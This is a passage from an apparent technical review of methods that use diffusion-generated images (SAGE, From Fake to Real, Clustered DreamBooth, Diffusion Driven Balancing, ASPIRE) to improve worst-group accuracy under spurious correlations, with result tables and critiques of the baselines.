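$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}\bigl(z_t,t,\tau(y,e_k)\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed training image with random noise $\epsilon$ mixed in at step $t$, and $\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}$ is the model's estimate of that noise. The text encoder $\tau$ converts the class name $y$ and the token's vector $e_k$ into input for the model. Training changes only the token vectors and a small set of added weights, $\Delta\theta$, while the original weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Because the prompt already names the class, the token tends to represent what else the cluster's images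 share, such as a forest background.

Examples in the paper suggest that this works. Changing the token while keeping the class name changed the background on Waterbirds and the person's gender on CelebA. The token produced the same background or gender even without a class name.

Fine-tuning matters because plain prompts are unreliable for rare groups. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, found that Stable Diffusion often generated water when prompted for a waterbird on land. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, added 229,000 images from plain prompts to a dataset of objects in varied settings. Worst-group accuracy went from 35.0% to 33.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

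Affinity propagation can split one kind of image into many clusters, which would then receive too many generated images between them. SAGE therefore merges two tokens of the same class if

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)>\beta\,\bar s_y,$$

where $\bar s_y$ is the average similarity between tokens in class $y$. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2.5 for Waterbirds and 4.0 for CelebA and MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs. Merging also works in chains, so if one token matches a second and the second matches a third, all three merge.

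Finally, the model generates the same number of images for every merged cluster. On Waterbirds, it generates 16 images for each of the 39 merged clusters, or 624 in total. The sizes of the generated sets for all three datasets are below, next to the size of the largest balanced subset of each validation split.

| Dataset | Merged clusters | Images per merged cluster | Generated set | Balanced validation set |
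|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39 | 16 | 624 | 532 |
| CelebA | 47 | 16 | 752 | 728 |
| MetaShift | 22 | 6 | 132 | 68 |

Clusters of equal size do not guarantee groups or classes of equal size. Since the number of clusters, 39, is odd, the two bird classes can't have the same number of images. If 24 of the merged clusters contained landbirds, for instance, the set would have 384 landbirds and 240 waterbirds.

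### Generated and real images on the same features

Unlike the other two datasets, MetaShift has validation and test images with a background that never occurs in training. Its 1,024 training images show cats on sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, while all of its validation and test images show the animals on shelves. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lower of the accuracies on cats and on dogs.

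Luo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks by ERM on the real training data, then refitted the last layer on three kinds of set: the generated set, a group-balanced subset of the validation split, and a set of real training images with the same merged clusters and the same number of images per cluster as the generated set. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over three runs. The last row is the full SAGE method, which also trains the feature extractor on generated images.

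| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no refitting | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Refitted on generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Refitted on balanced validation images | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Refitted on real training images, same clusters and sizes | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Generated images outperformed the real training images by 5.1 points on Waterbirds, 10.5 on CelebA and 5.5 on MetaShift. Luo and colleagues attribute this to chance in which real images remain after they trim large clusters, but 16 generated images are also a random draw. A likelier reason is that the extractor had trained on all the real images and none of the generated ones. Without using generated images, Kirichenko and colleagues also got better results with images the extractor had not trained on than with reused ones. Clustering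 and balancing a held-out slice of the training split would show how much of SAGE's advantage comes simply from using images that are new to the extractor.

However, the generated images may not be entirely new. The diffusion model trained on the same photographs for 100 epochs, and with small clusters it could have learned to reproduce some of them closely. The paper does not measure how varied its generated images are.

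The comparison with validation images gave mixed results. Validation images gave 3.8 points higher accuracy on Waterbirds, even though there were fewer of them. Generated images led by 3.9 points on MetaShift, but there were almost twice as many of them. When the researchers generated only 88 MetaShift images, accuracy was 68.5%, slightly below the 69.5% from 68 validation images. Set size therefore probably explains the generated images' lead on MetaShift, but it can't explain their 16.7-point lead on CelebA, where the two sets are nearly the same size.

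### The weak validation baseline on CelebA

The CelebA lead depends on a surprisingly poor result for validation data. Luo and colleagues got 62.8% from the validation split, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% from the same split with DFR. Both used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

For this comparison, Luo and colleagues simplified DFR by fitting the layer once, instead of averaging ten fits on different balanced subsets, and by leaving out the $\ell_1$ penalty. They did this for both generated and validation images. Neither change alone accounts for the gap. In the original DFR experiments, a single fit with the penalty gave about 85%, and leaving out only the penalty gave 86.0%. If the two drops added up, making both changes would give about 83%.

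Omitting the $\ell_1$ penalty and averaging together could do more harm than omitting them separately. With 2,048 features and 728 images, many different layers can fit the data perfectly. Without a penalty, the layer that training finds depends heavily on the optimiser and on which images are in the subset. Averaging would normally reduce that variation. But LaBonte and colleagues reached 87.0% without the $\ell_1$ penalty or averaging, though they did use an $\ell_2$ penalty, balanced batches and a class-balanced extractor.

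The 62.8% also looks unusually low compared with other results. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) flags twelve DFR runs on CelebA for falling below a reference level of 85%, but even those scored between 80.8% and 84.7%. On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues' simplified version was only about three points below the published DFR result. The CelebA features can't fully explain the low score either, because a layer fitted to generated images scored 79.5% on them.

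The closest precedent is the 67.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues got on CelebA with group-balanced sampling. That result was probably due more to other settings than to the sampling. The optimiser or the length of training could have similarly lowered the SAGE baseline.

A further experiment suggests that the simplified procedure is fragile on CelebA. Luo and colleagues again refitted the last layer on validation data, but used features from a network trained on both real and generated images. Worst-group accuracy rose by 18.5 points, which would put it at about 81%. Izmailov and colleagues, using full DFR, had found that ERM and group DRO features differed by less than two points on CelebA, so it would be surprising if better features alone explained the gain.

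Luo and colleagues offer two explanations for why the generated set performs better. It balances finer categories than the four labelled groups, and results from a single validation subset depend on which majority images happen to remain in it. The finer balancing could be a lasting advantage, but averaging over subsets would reduce the effect of which images remain.

The CelebA result therefore shows that generated images worked better with one simplified fitting procedure. It does not show whether they would still do better with the penalty and averaging restored, or how much each source would improve. Published DFR on validation images outperforms even the full SAGE method, 88.3% to 85.7%. The missing experiment is to fit both sets with full DFR on the same features.

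### What the full method adds

Full SAGE generates as many extra training images as there are real ones, with more from rare clusters than from common ones. It trains the whole network on the combined data, then refits the last layer on the balanced generated set. It scores 3.6 points higher on Waterbirds, 6.2 on CelebA and 5.7 on MetaShift than refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM model on the balanced set. The balanced set accounts for most of the total improvement over ERM, from about 62% on MetaShift to 85% on CelebA.

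On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%, while on the other two datasets it rose by three to five points.

Luo and colleagues report that full SAGE beats the best earlier method without group labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. Their comparison leaves out MARLA, which fits the last layer to a held-out slice of real training data. Without group labels, MARLA scores 0.6 points higher than full SAGE on Waterbirds and 2.9 points lower on CelebA. When SAGE's generated set is used with ordinary features, it scores below MARLA on both datasets, so these figures provide no evidence that generating images works better than holding out real ones. However, the SAGE and MARLA results come from different papers with different training settings.

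Stable Diffusion was trained on many photographs of birds, pets and celebrities, so Luo and colleagues also tested full SAGE on skin lesions, where hair and gel bubbles act as spurious attributes. SAGE reached an area under the ROC curve of 57.8%, against 38.9% for ERM and 55.1% for the best earlier method. Its lead over that method is within the variation between runs, and 57.8% is not far above the 50% expected from random ranking.

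### How many images to generate

Luo and colleagues tried three numbers of images per merged cluster on each dataset, again with ordinary ERM features.

| Dataset | Images per merged cluster | Size of set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8 | 312 | 84.1% |
| | 12 | 468 | 88.6% |
| | 16 | 624 | 85.9% |
| CelebA | 8 | 376 | 80.2% |
| | 12 | 564 | 82.6% |
| | 16 | 752 | 79.5% |
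| MetaShift | 2 | 44 | 62.6% |
| | 4 | 88 | 68.5% |
| | 6 | 132 | 73.4% |

Refitting on the smallest MetaShift set gave 62.6% accuracy, lower than the 64.2% for ERM without refitting. Accuracy on MetaShift was still rising at the largest size tested, so 132 images may be too few.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy rose and then fell as the image set grew. It is hard to see why the last 150 or so images would do harm if they resemble the others, and part of the pattern may be noise from fitting 2,048 features without a penalty. The spread on Waterbirds, 4.5 points, is larger than the 3.8-point gap between generated and validation images. On CelebA, every set size beat the weak validation baseline by at least 16 points.

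The researchers chose 16, 16 and 6 images per cluster before running these tests, and they report the results for those numbers rather than the higher accuracies at 12 images, to avoid choosing the number by test accuracy. However, both the number of images and the merging multiplier $\beta$ differ between datasets, and there is no rule for setting them on a new one.

### What the clusters capture

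SAGE can only balance groups that its clusters separate. Luo and colleagues check this with *purity*, the share of images whose spurious attribute is the most common one in their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_{k}\max_a\bigl|\{i\in C_k:\ a_i=a\}\bigr|.$$

Here $C_k$ is a cluster, $a_i$ is the attribute of image $i$, and $N$ is the number of images. They used the true attributes only for this check. There can be some purity even without clustering, because most images in a class may share an attribute. The third column below gives the purity from treating each whole class as one cluster, calculated from the group counts.

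| Dataset | Clusters (CLIP) | Each class as one cluster | CLIP | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 86.0% | 93.7% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 58.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% | 95.6% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 63.2% | 72.5% | 72.6% | 71.1% |

CLIP features clearly separate men from women on CelebA. They do less well on Waterbirds, where clusters from DINOv2, another general-purpose image encoder, barely improve on the classes themselves. On MetaShift, clusters average only about ten images, and small clusters tend to score higher by chance.

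High purity is also weak evidence that a very rare group has been clustered correctly. At 98.2% purity, about 3,300 CelebA images are in clusters where the other gender is more common. All 1,569 blond men in these data could be among them, though the gain in worst-group accuracy suggests that many are not.

The purity figures also don't describe the clusters that SAGE balances. Luo and colleagues computed them on new clusters of the combined training and validation splits, and the Waterbirds validation split adds 599 minority images to the 240 in the training split. They also left similar clusters unmerged, and merging can never raise purity.

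Also, not every cluster corresponds to a spurious attribute. A rare cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting, and SAGE gives it as many images as it gives a cluster of waterbirds on land.

### Why a missing group stays missing

SAGE can enlarge rare groups in Waterbirds. Two of the clusters contain birds on the opposite background from usual and have only 25 training images each, but once the generator has a token for such a cluster, it can produce any number of similar images. Luo and colleagues estimate that waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to 12.5% of the combined training data for the full method, which would be about 1,200 images instead of 56. They base this estimate on the make-up of the source clusters, not on inspecting the generated images.

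Clustering can't do the same for a group with no examples, because every cluster contains at least one real image, its exemplar. If all the waterbirds in the training data were on water, every waterbird cluster would show water, so no token would stand for a waterbird on land. Making the clusters smaller or generating more images would not help.

SAGE clusters each class separately and never shares tokens between classes, so it does not combine the class name "waterbird" with a token learned from landbirds in a forest. Combining them would also require someone to work out which tokens describe the background and which describe the bird, and SAGE is meant to do without that knowledge.

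MetaShift is a case of this kind, because the training data contains no animals on shelves, no cats on benches and no dogs on sofas. The generated images presumably keep the same pairings of animal and background. If so, the improvement from 64.2% to 73.4% must come from something else, such as fresh images or a better mix of poses and breeds.

### Labels, computing time and unchecked images

SAGE needs class labels on the training split but no validation data. Most of its computing time goes to fine-tuning the diffusion model, which took about 16 GPU-hours for Waterbirds, 128 for CelebA and 8 for MetaShift on RTX 4090s. Generating the extra training images for the full method took another 1, 24 and 0.5 GPU-hours, respectively. At those rates, the much smaller reweighting sets would each take under ten minutes to generate.

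DFR on the CelebA validation split needs roughly 3,500 group labels, which would take about five hours to collect at five seconds per image. When the spurious attribute is known and easy to see, labelling probably takes less effort than fine-tuning a generator. SAGE makes more sense when nobody knows which attribute to label.

A generated image takes its class label from the prompt, so the label is wrong if the model generates the wrong bird. Basu and colleagues score their generated images with CLIP and discard the lowest-scoring quarter. In an experiment on complex scenes, Liang and colleagues use a segmentation model to reject images without the expected objects. SAGE has no such filter, and Luo and colleagues list the lack of a measure of class accuracy as a limitation.

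### Other generated reweighting sets

An earlier method, *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023), produced a partly generated set. It looks for spurious features by editing images. It takes training images that an ERM network classifies correctly, captions them, and uses GPT-4 to list the objects and background in each caption. It then removes one object at a time, or replaces the background, and runs the network again. If the prediction becomes wrong, it treats whatever it changed as a possible spurious feature. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the edited images to generate new images without that feature.

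For DFR, the researchers added the generated images to a balanced set of real training images. On the first three datasets below, this doubled the number of minority images, and they used group labels to decide how many to add. SpuCo Dogs pairs big and small dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes whose training images always include a spurious feature, such as dogs in front of a dog sled.

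| Dataset | DFR | DFR with generated images added |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.7% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| SpuCo Dogs | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Hard ImageNet | 33.3% | 37.5% |

The content of the added images matters more than their number. Images from a general-purpose augmentation method, which kept the spurious features, lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy by 2.2 to 6.7 points. The Waterbirds gain is less convincing than it looks, because Kirichenko and colleagues reached 90.2% by reusing training images, without generated ones. On CelebA, the baseline is close to the 80.7% they reported, so the five-point gain is better evidence that generated images can improve a reused set.

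Unlike SAGE, ASPIRE can produce a group that is missing from the training data, since removing the dogs from a picture of a dog sled doesn't require an existing picture of a sled without dogs. On Hard ImageNet, a test of this ability, refitting the last layer gave a gain of only 4.2 points. It is also unclear how Ghosh and colleagues balanced the baseline's reweighting set with no minority images to put in it. Training the whole network on real and generated images together helped far more on this dataset, raising ERM's worst-group accuracy from 12.6% to 50.1%.

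## Generated groups used to train the features

Last-layer retraining can only reweight features the network has already learned. Several methods therefore use generated images earlier, to train the feature extractor. A generator can supply thousands of images of waterbirds on land, where the Waterbirds training split has 56. But generated images differ from real ones in ways a network can detect. If most minority examples are generated and most majority examples are real, those differences become a new spurious attribute.

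### The real-versus-generated shortcut

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) shows how this can happen even when all the groups are the same size. In the following invented example, adding generated images brings every group up to 950 images.

| Group | Real images | Generated images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| landbird, water | 50 | 900 | 950 |
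| waterbird, land | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| waterbird, water | 950 | 0 | 950 |

Over the whole set, the background gives no information about the bird. But 95% of the birds on land in the real images are landbirds, while all the birds on land in the generated images are waterbirds. A network that can tell the two sources apart could learn that land means a landbird in a real image and a waterbird in a generated one, and the reverse for water. It would then classify 3,700 of the 3,800 images correctly without using the bird's features, but it would get every minority example wrong on real test images.

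More generated images can't remove the pattern, because they don't change the proportions among the real ones. Qraitem and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $Y$ be the class, $B$ the spurious attribute and $G$ the source of the image. Suppose that in the real data, one class has more images with attribute $b$ than with $b'$, while another class has more with $b'$ than with $b$. Then every dataset made by adding generated images satisfies

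$$P(Y\mid B,G)\neq P(Y).$$

The theorem doesn't say how much a network will rely on the pattern, which has to come from experiments.

### Pretraining on generated images, then finetuning on real ones

To keep the network from learning separate rules for real and generated images, *From Fake to Real* never mixes them in the same training stage. Qraitem and colleagues first train the whole network on generated images with equal groups, then finetune it on the real data. Because the real data is still skewed, finetuning on it can bring back the original correlation, so they also tried finetuning with group DRO or group-balanced sampling.

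They compared this with two single-stage ways of mixing real and generated images. One fills up the smaller groups with generated images, as in the table above, and the other adds a balanced generated set to the real data. All three methods used the same number of generated images. The results below are for SpuCo Animals, which pairs two classes of dog and two of bird with different backgrounds, and are averaged over four correlation strengths from 95% to 99.9%.

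| Training data | Worst group, real test images | Worst group, generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | – |
| Generated only | 51.2% | – |
| Mixed, smaller groups filled up | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Mixed, balanced set added | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Real, then generated | 59.6% | – |
| Generated, then real | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Filling the smaller groups with generated images left the network 13 points behind the two-stage method on real images, although this result varied by about eight points between runs. The network was also 20 points behind on generated images, as one would expect if it had learned a different background rule for each source. Mixing real and generated images was still much better than using real images alone.

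Balance accounts for only part of the improvement. On CelebA-HQ, where the task was to detect a smile and gender was the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.9% without generated images to 82.3% with pretraining on balanced generated images. Pretraining on generated images as skewed as the real ones gave 69.6%, nearly half of the gain. Leaving gender out of the prompts gave 77.6%, so the method can help even when nobody names the spurious attribute, provided the generator varies it.

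Pretraining on generated images helped DFR least. Averaged over three datasets and all the correlation strengths, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points for both group DRO and balanced sampling, but by only four for DFR. DFR already used a balanced set of real validation images, which had provided most of the improvement that better features could add.

The learning rate for finetuning also needs careful tuning. Qraitem and colleagues chose it on a validation set with as few as ten images in some groups, where one misclassified image changes a group's accuracy by ten points. Some of the rates they list are as low as $10^{-9}$, which would hardly change the weights. In those runs, the network may have avoided relearning the correlation mainly because it learned very little from the real data.

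### Clustered DreamBooth

Basu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by freezing the features before the network trains on any real images from the dataset. They also replace the general-purpose generator with generators fine-tuned on the dataset.

They divide the images in each known group into clusters with similar CLIP features. They then fine-tune a copy of Stable Diffusion on each cluster with DreamBooth, a method that ties an invented word to the content of a few images. DreamBooth normally learns a single object from three to five pictures, so a whole group, such as all the blond men in CelebA, is too varied for one model. They use three clusters per group for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA, which gives 12 and 80 fine-tuned generators, respectively.

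The generators produce 5,000 images per group. Basu and colleagues keep the 3,750 that best match the class name and the average CLIP features of the group's real images. Keeping a random 3,750 instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points. They train a ResNet-50 on the balanced images, freeze its feature extractor and refit the last layer on the entire real training split, balancing the classes but not the groups.

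This reverses the order in DFR, where the features come from skewed data and the last layer from balanced data.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from their experiments. UTKFace is a set of face photographs. The network predicts gender from them, and age is the spurious attribute. The last three columns are for versions of the datasets in which 99.9% of the images follow the spurious correlation.

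| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| From Fake to Real | 69.5% | 68.9% | 67.4% | 57.3% | 22.8% | 55.0% |
| Plain prompts | 74.6% | 76.4% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| One DreamBooth model per group | 89.3% | 82.1% | 57.9% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.9% |
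| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

On the original datasets, Clustered DreamBooth did worse than group DRO, which uses the same group labels and needs no generator. The generated images helped when almost no real minority examples remained. In that case, group DRO fell to 30.5% or less, while Clustered DreamBooth stayed above 80% on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Refitting the last layer on all the real images added less than one point on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the network trained only on generated images already scored 87.4% and 83.9%. It added nine points on UTKFace. Refitting on a group-balanced subset instead made no clear difference on Waterbirds or CelebA, and lowered UTKFace from 76.0% to 70.2%. Once the features come from balanced data, balancing the groups in the reweighting set seems to matter much less, and the images lost to subsetting may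 matter more.

The best CelebA result, 88.8%, came from finetuning the whole network, not just the last layer, on a group-balanced subset of the real training images. This was about the same as DFR on validation data. The balance was essential. In the 99.9% version of CelebA, finetuning the whole network on the skewed data with group DRO gave 64.4%, while refitting only the last layer gave 81.8%.

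Basu and colleagues also provide strong evidence for the real-versus-generated shortcut. When they mixed real and generated CelebA images to make all groups equally common, and trained in one stage, worst-group accuracy was 46.7%, no better than ERM. Ghosh and colleagues list 86.2% for ordinary training on a balanced subset of real CelebA images. Balancing the groups with generated images therefore did almost nothing to improve worst-group accuracy.

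Their comparison with *From Fake to Real* is less informative. They credit last-layer retraining for their plain-prompt version's average advantage of 2.4 points on the original datasets. But that version was already ahead by 20 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA after pretraining, and finetuning the whole network then closed part of the gap. The prompts, the filtering and an extra loss term that separates the classes are more likely explanations.

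### Generating a group without using its images

The experiments with 99.9% correlation come close to testing what happens when a group is missing. Basu and colleagues had too few minority images to fine-tune on, so they used models fine-tuned on the majority groups. To generate waterbirds on land, they took the model fine-tuned on waterbirds on water and prompted it for land, with water as a negative prompt. Leaving the invented word that DreamBooth had learned out of the prompt made the images more accurate. This method used no real images of waterbirds on land from the dataset, although Stable Diffusion had probably seen similar pictures in its original training.

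This worked on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on UTKFace, where the generators had to turn boys into girls. Some of the resulting images still showed boys, and others were grey or looked unlike those in the dataset. Accuracy on girls fell to 60.5%, below the 67.8% from plain prompts.

*Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) reports that standard diffusion models don't treat attributes as independent even after training on every combination, and that the problem is much worse when some combinations are missing. A generator is therefore least reliable for groups missing from its training data, which are the ones that most need generated examples.

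### Editing majority images into minority ones

In *DDB: Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations*, Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) generate only part of each image. They take a majority image, such as a landbird in a forest, and repaint the bird as a waterbird while keeping the real forest, which produces a waterbird on land.

An ERM network first picks out the source images, since those with the lowest loss in each class mostly belong to the majority group. A segmentation model, LangSAM, then finds the object from its class name and produces a mask $M$, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The diffusion model adds noise only inside the mask:

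$$z_t=(1-M)\odot z_0+M\odot\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\bigr).$$

Here $z_0$ is the compressed original image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains at step $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The model redraws the object as the other class as it removes the noise. The prompt includes a word whose meaning Parast and colleagues learned from 20 to 40 minority images per class.

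Many edits fail, so two tests based on the ERM network filter the results. The first requires the network's confidence in the old class to fall below its average for that class, because otherwise the edit has probably changed too little. The second requires the repainted region to contribute enough to the score for the new class, as measured by integrated gradients, an attribution method. The tests rejected 75% of the dogs repainted as cats on MetaShift, where many of the dogs are tiny or hidden. On CelebA, they rejected 62% of the attempts to make hair blond, often because the person was bald or wore a hat.

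Parast and colleagues then retrain the whole network on the real and edited images together.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing, no pruning | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| DFR on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

The method matched DFR on Waterbirds, beat it by eight points on MetaShift and fell 2.5 points short on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure may be somewhat lucky, because it comes from learning the prompt word from 30 images, and using 20 or 40 gave about 90%. The reported variation of 0.1 points comes from repeating only the retraining, not the generation.

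The shortcut makes these results surprising, because the method mixes both sources in one stage and its edited images mostly reverse the real correlation. One possible reason is that most of each edited image is real, which may make the source harder to detect. The loss may also help. It multiplies the average loss on each set of edited images by a factor between 1 and 10 and adds the result to the average loss on the real data, so even a few thousand edited images count for at least as much as the entire real training split. Parast and colleagues didn't compare one-stage training with two-stage training.

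Choosing sources by low loss works only if a class has a clear majority. On CelebA, 5,125 of the 12,000 non-blond people selected were women, and giving them blond hair only adds more blond women, who are already a large group. Choosing the groups by label raised worst-group accuracy to 87.1% at best, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

### ASPIRE and the limits of adding images

ASPIRE uses GPT-4 and image editing to find the spurious features, then generates images without them. Ghosh and colleagues added the same images either to the training data of an ERM network or to DFR's reweighting set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 50.5% with ERM and 85.5% with DFR. Most of that gap is not due to the images, because without them ERM scored 43.4% and DFR 80.5%.

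ERM gains little because doubling the 1,387 blond men raises their share of the training data from 0.9% to only 1.7%. In DFR's balanced subset, the same addition allows every group to double in size.

Luo and colleagues added far more generated images, as many as there were real ones, and got a similar result. Before they retrained the last layer on SAGE's generated set, their network scored 49.8% on CelebA, compared with 44.6% with real data alone and 44.1% with images from plain prompts. Adding generated images to ordinary training therefore left the CelebA score at about 50% in both studies. The much larger improvements came with last-layer retraining, separate stages or heavy weighting.

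Hard ImageNet seems to be an exception. Its training set has no minority images, and adding ASPIRE's generated images improved ERM by more than 37 points. But the same images improved group DRO by only 1.8 points, from 65.6%. It is unclear how group DRO did so well without them, since it had no minority examples to upweight, so the low ERM baseline may have causes other than the missing groups.

Generating new images was worth the effort compared with using the edited ones directly. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with the full procedure and 65.8% with only the edited images. Leaving out the search for spurious backgrounds lowered it to 66.4%, and leaving out the search for spurious objects lowered it to 70.7%. (The paper's text describes objects as the more important of the two, which contradicts these figures.)

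*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) generates images that amplify the spurious correlation instead of reducing it, using a diffusion model's tendency to learn that correlation. The images support debiasing methods that work without group labels.

### What each method needs

The methods differ greatly in the labels and outside models they require.

| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | Outside models | Can it create a missing group? |
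|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Fake to Real | only for finetuning with group DRO or balanced sampling | for choosing settings | Stable Diffusion | yes, if a prompt can describe it |
| Clustered DreamBooth | every image | none | Stable Diffusion, CLIP | yes, with a generator from another group |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | none | for choosing settings, and optionally for finding minority images | Stable Diffusion, LangSAM | in principle, by editing |
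| ASPIRE | for deciding how many images to add | depends on the classifier's training method | seven, including GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion | yes, by removing or replacing a feature |

The first two methods also require someone to name the spurious attribute. Diffusion Driven Balancing needs only the class names, because it changes the object and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It can generate images without learning from minority examples, and it reached 88.9% on Waterbirds this way, but the classifier's training data still included the 56 real images of waterbirds on land.

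Of the four, only Clustered DreamBooth used no validation data to choose the classifier's settings. Basu and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and penalty for all the datasets.

### Generated text and medical images

The papers on these four methods test them only on ordinary photographs. The closest experiment on text is in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026). They fine-tune a diffusion model to generate rare combinations of label and attribute more accurately, then train classifiers on its output. Their datasets include law students' records and online comments from Jigsaw.

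If $\epsilon$ is the noise in a corrupted example and $\hat\epsilon$ the original model's estimate of it, Sakurai and Yamanishi train the new model to predict

$$\tilde\epsilon=\hat\epsilon+\eta\,w\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),\qquad w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)},$$

where $y$ is the label, $a$ the attribute and $\eta$ the step size. The weight $w$ makes the correction larger for rare combinations. With CelebA's counts, for example, 14.9% of all people but only 2.0% of men are blond, so blond men would get a weight of about 7.3. If a combination never occurs, $P(y\mid a)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. The method therefore can't create a missing group, and the paper's assumptions rule that case out.

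Sakurai and Yamanishi report that the generated data reduced differences between groups, for instance in false positive rates. These differences are a measure of fairness and don't show whether worst-group accuracy improved.

Generated comments pose a further problem, because changing the identity mentioned in a comment can change whether the comment is toxic. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used human annotators to check for this. Its generators rewrote CivilComments examples to remove references to, for example, Islam, and the annotators judged whether each rewrite was fluent, no longer contained the reference, and kept the original's label and meaning. The rewrites were intended for testing classifiers, not training them.

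A language model can also help with text without writing training data. In *UNMASK* (2026), it proposes possible shortcuts, much as GPT-4 helps to do for images in ASPIRE, and statistical tests filter the proposals. DFR based on these shortcuts reached 71.8% with BERT on the 16-group version of CivilComments, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labelled groups, so existing comments may be enough when the difficulty is finding the groups. On sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on syntax, however, DFR did no better than ERM.

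The evidence from medicine is even weaker. In the skin-lesion test where SAGE scored only slightly above random ranking, group DRO's area under the ROC curve was 36.4%, far enough below 50% to suggest that the correlation reverses in the test images. So SAGE corrected most of a misleading pattern but gained little ability to recognise malignant lesions. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on ordinary pictures, and the diagnosis for a generated lesion comes from the prompt, with no biopsy to confirm it.
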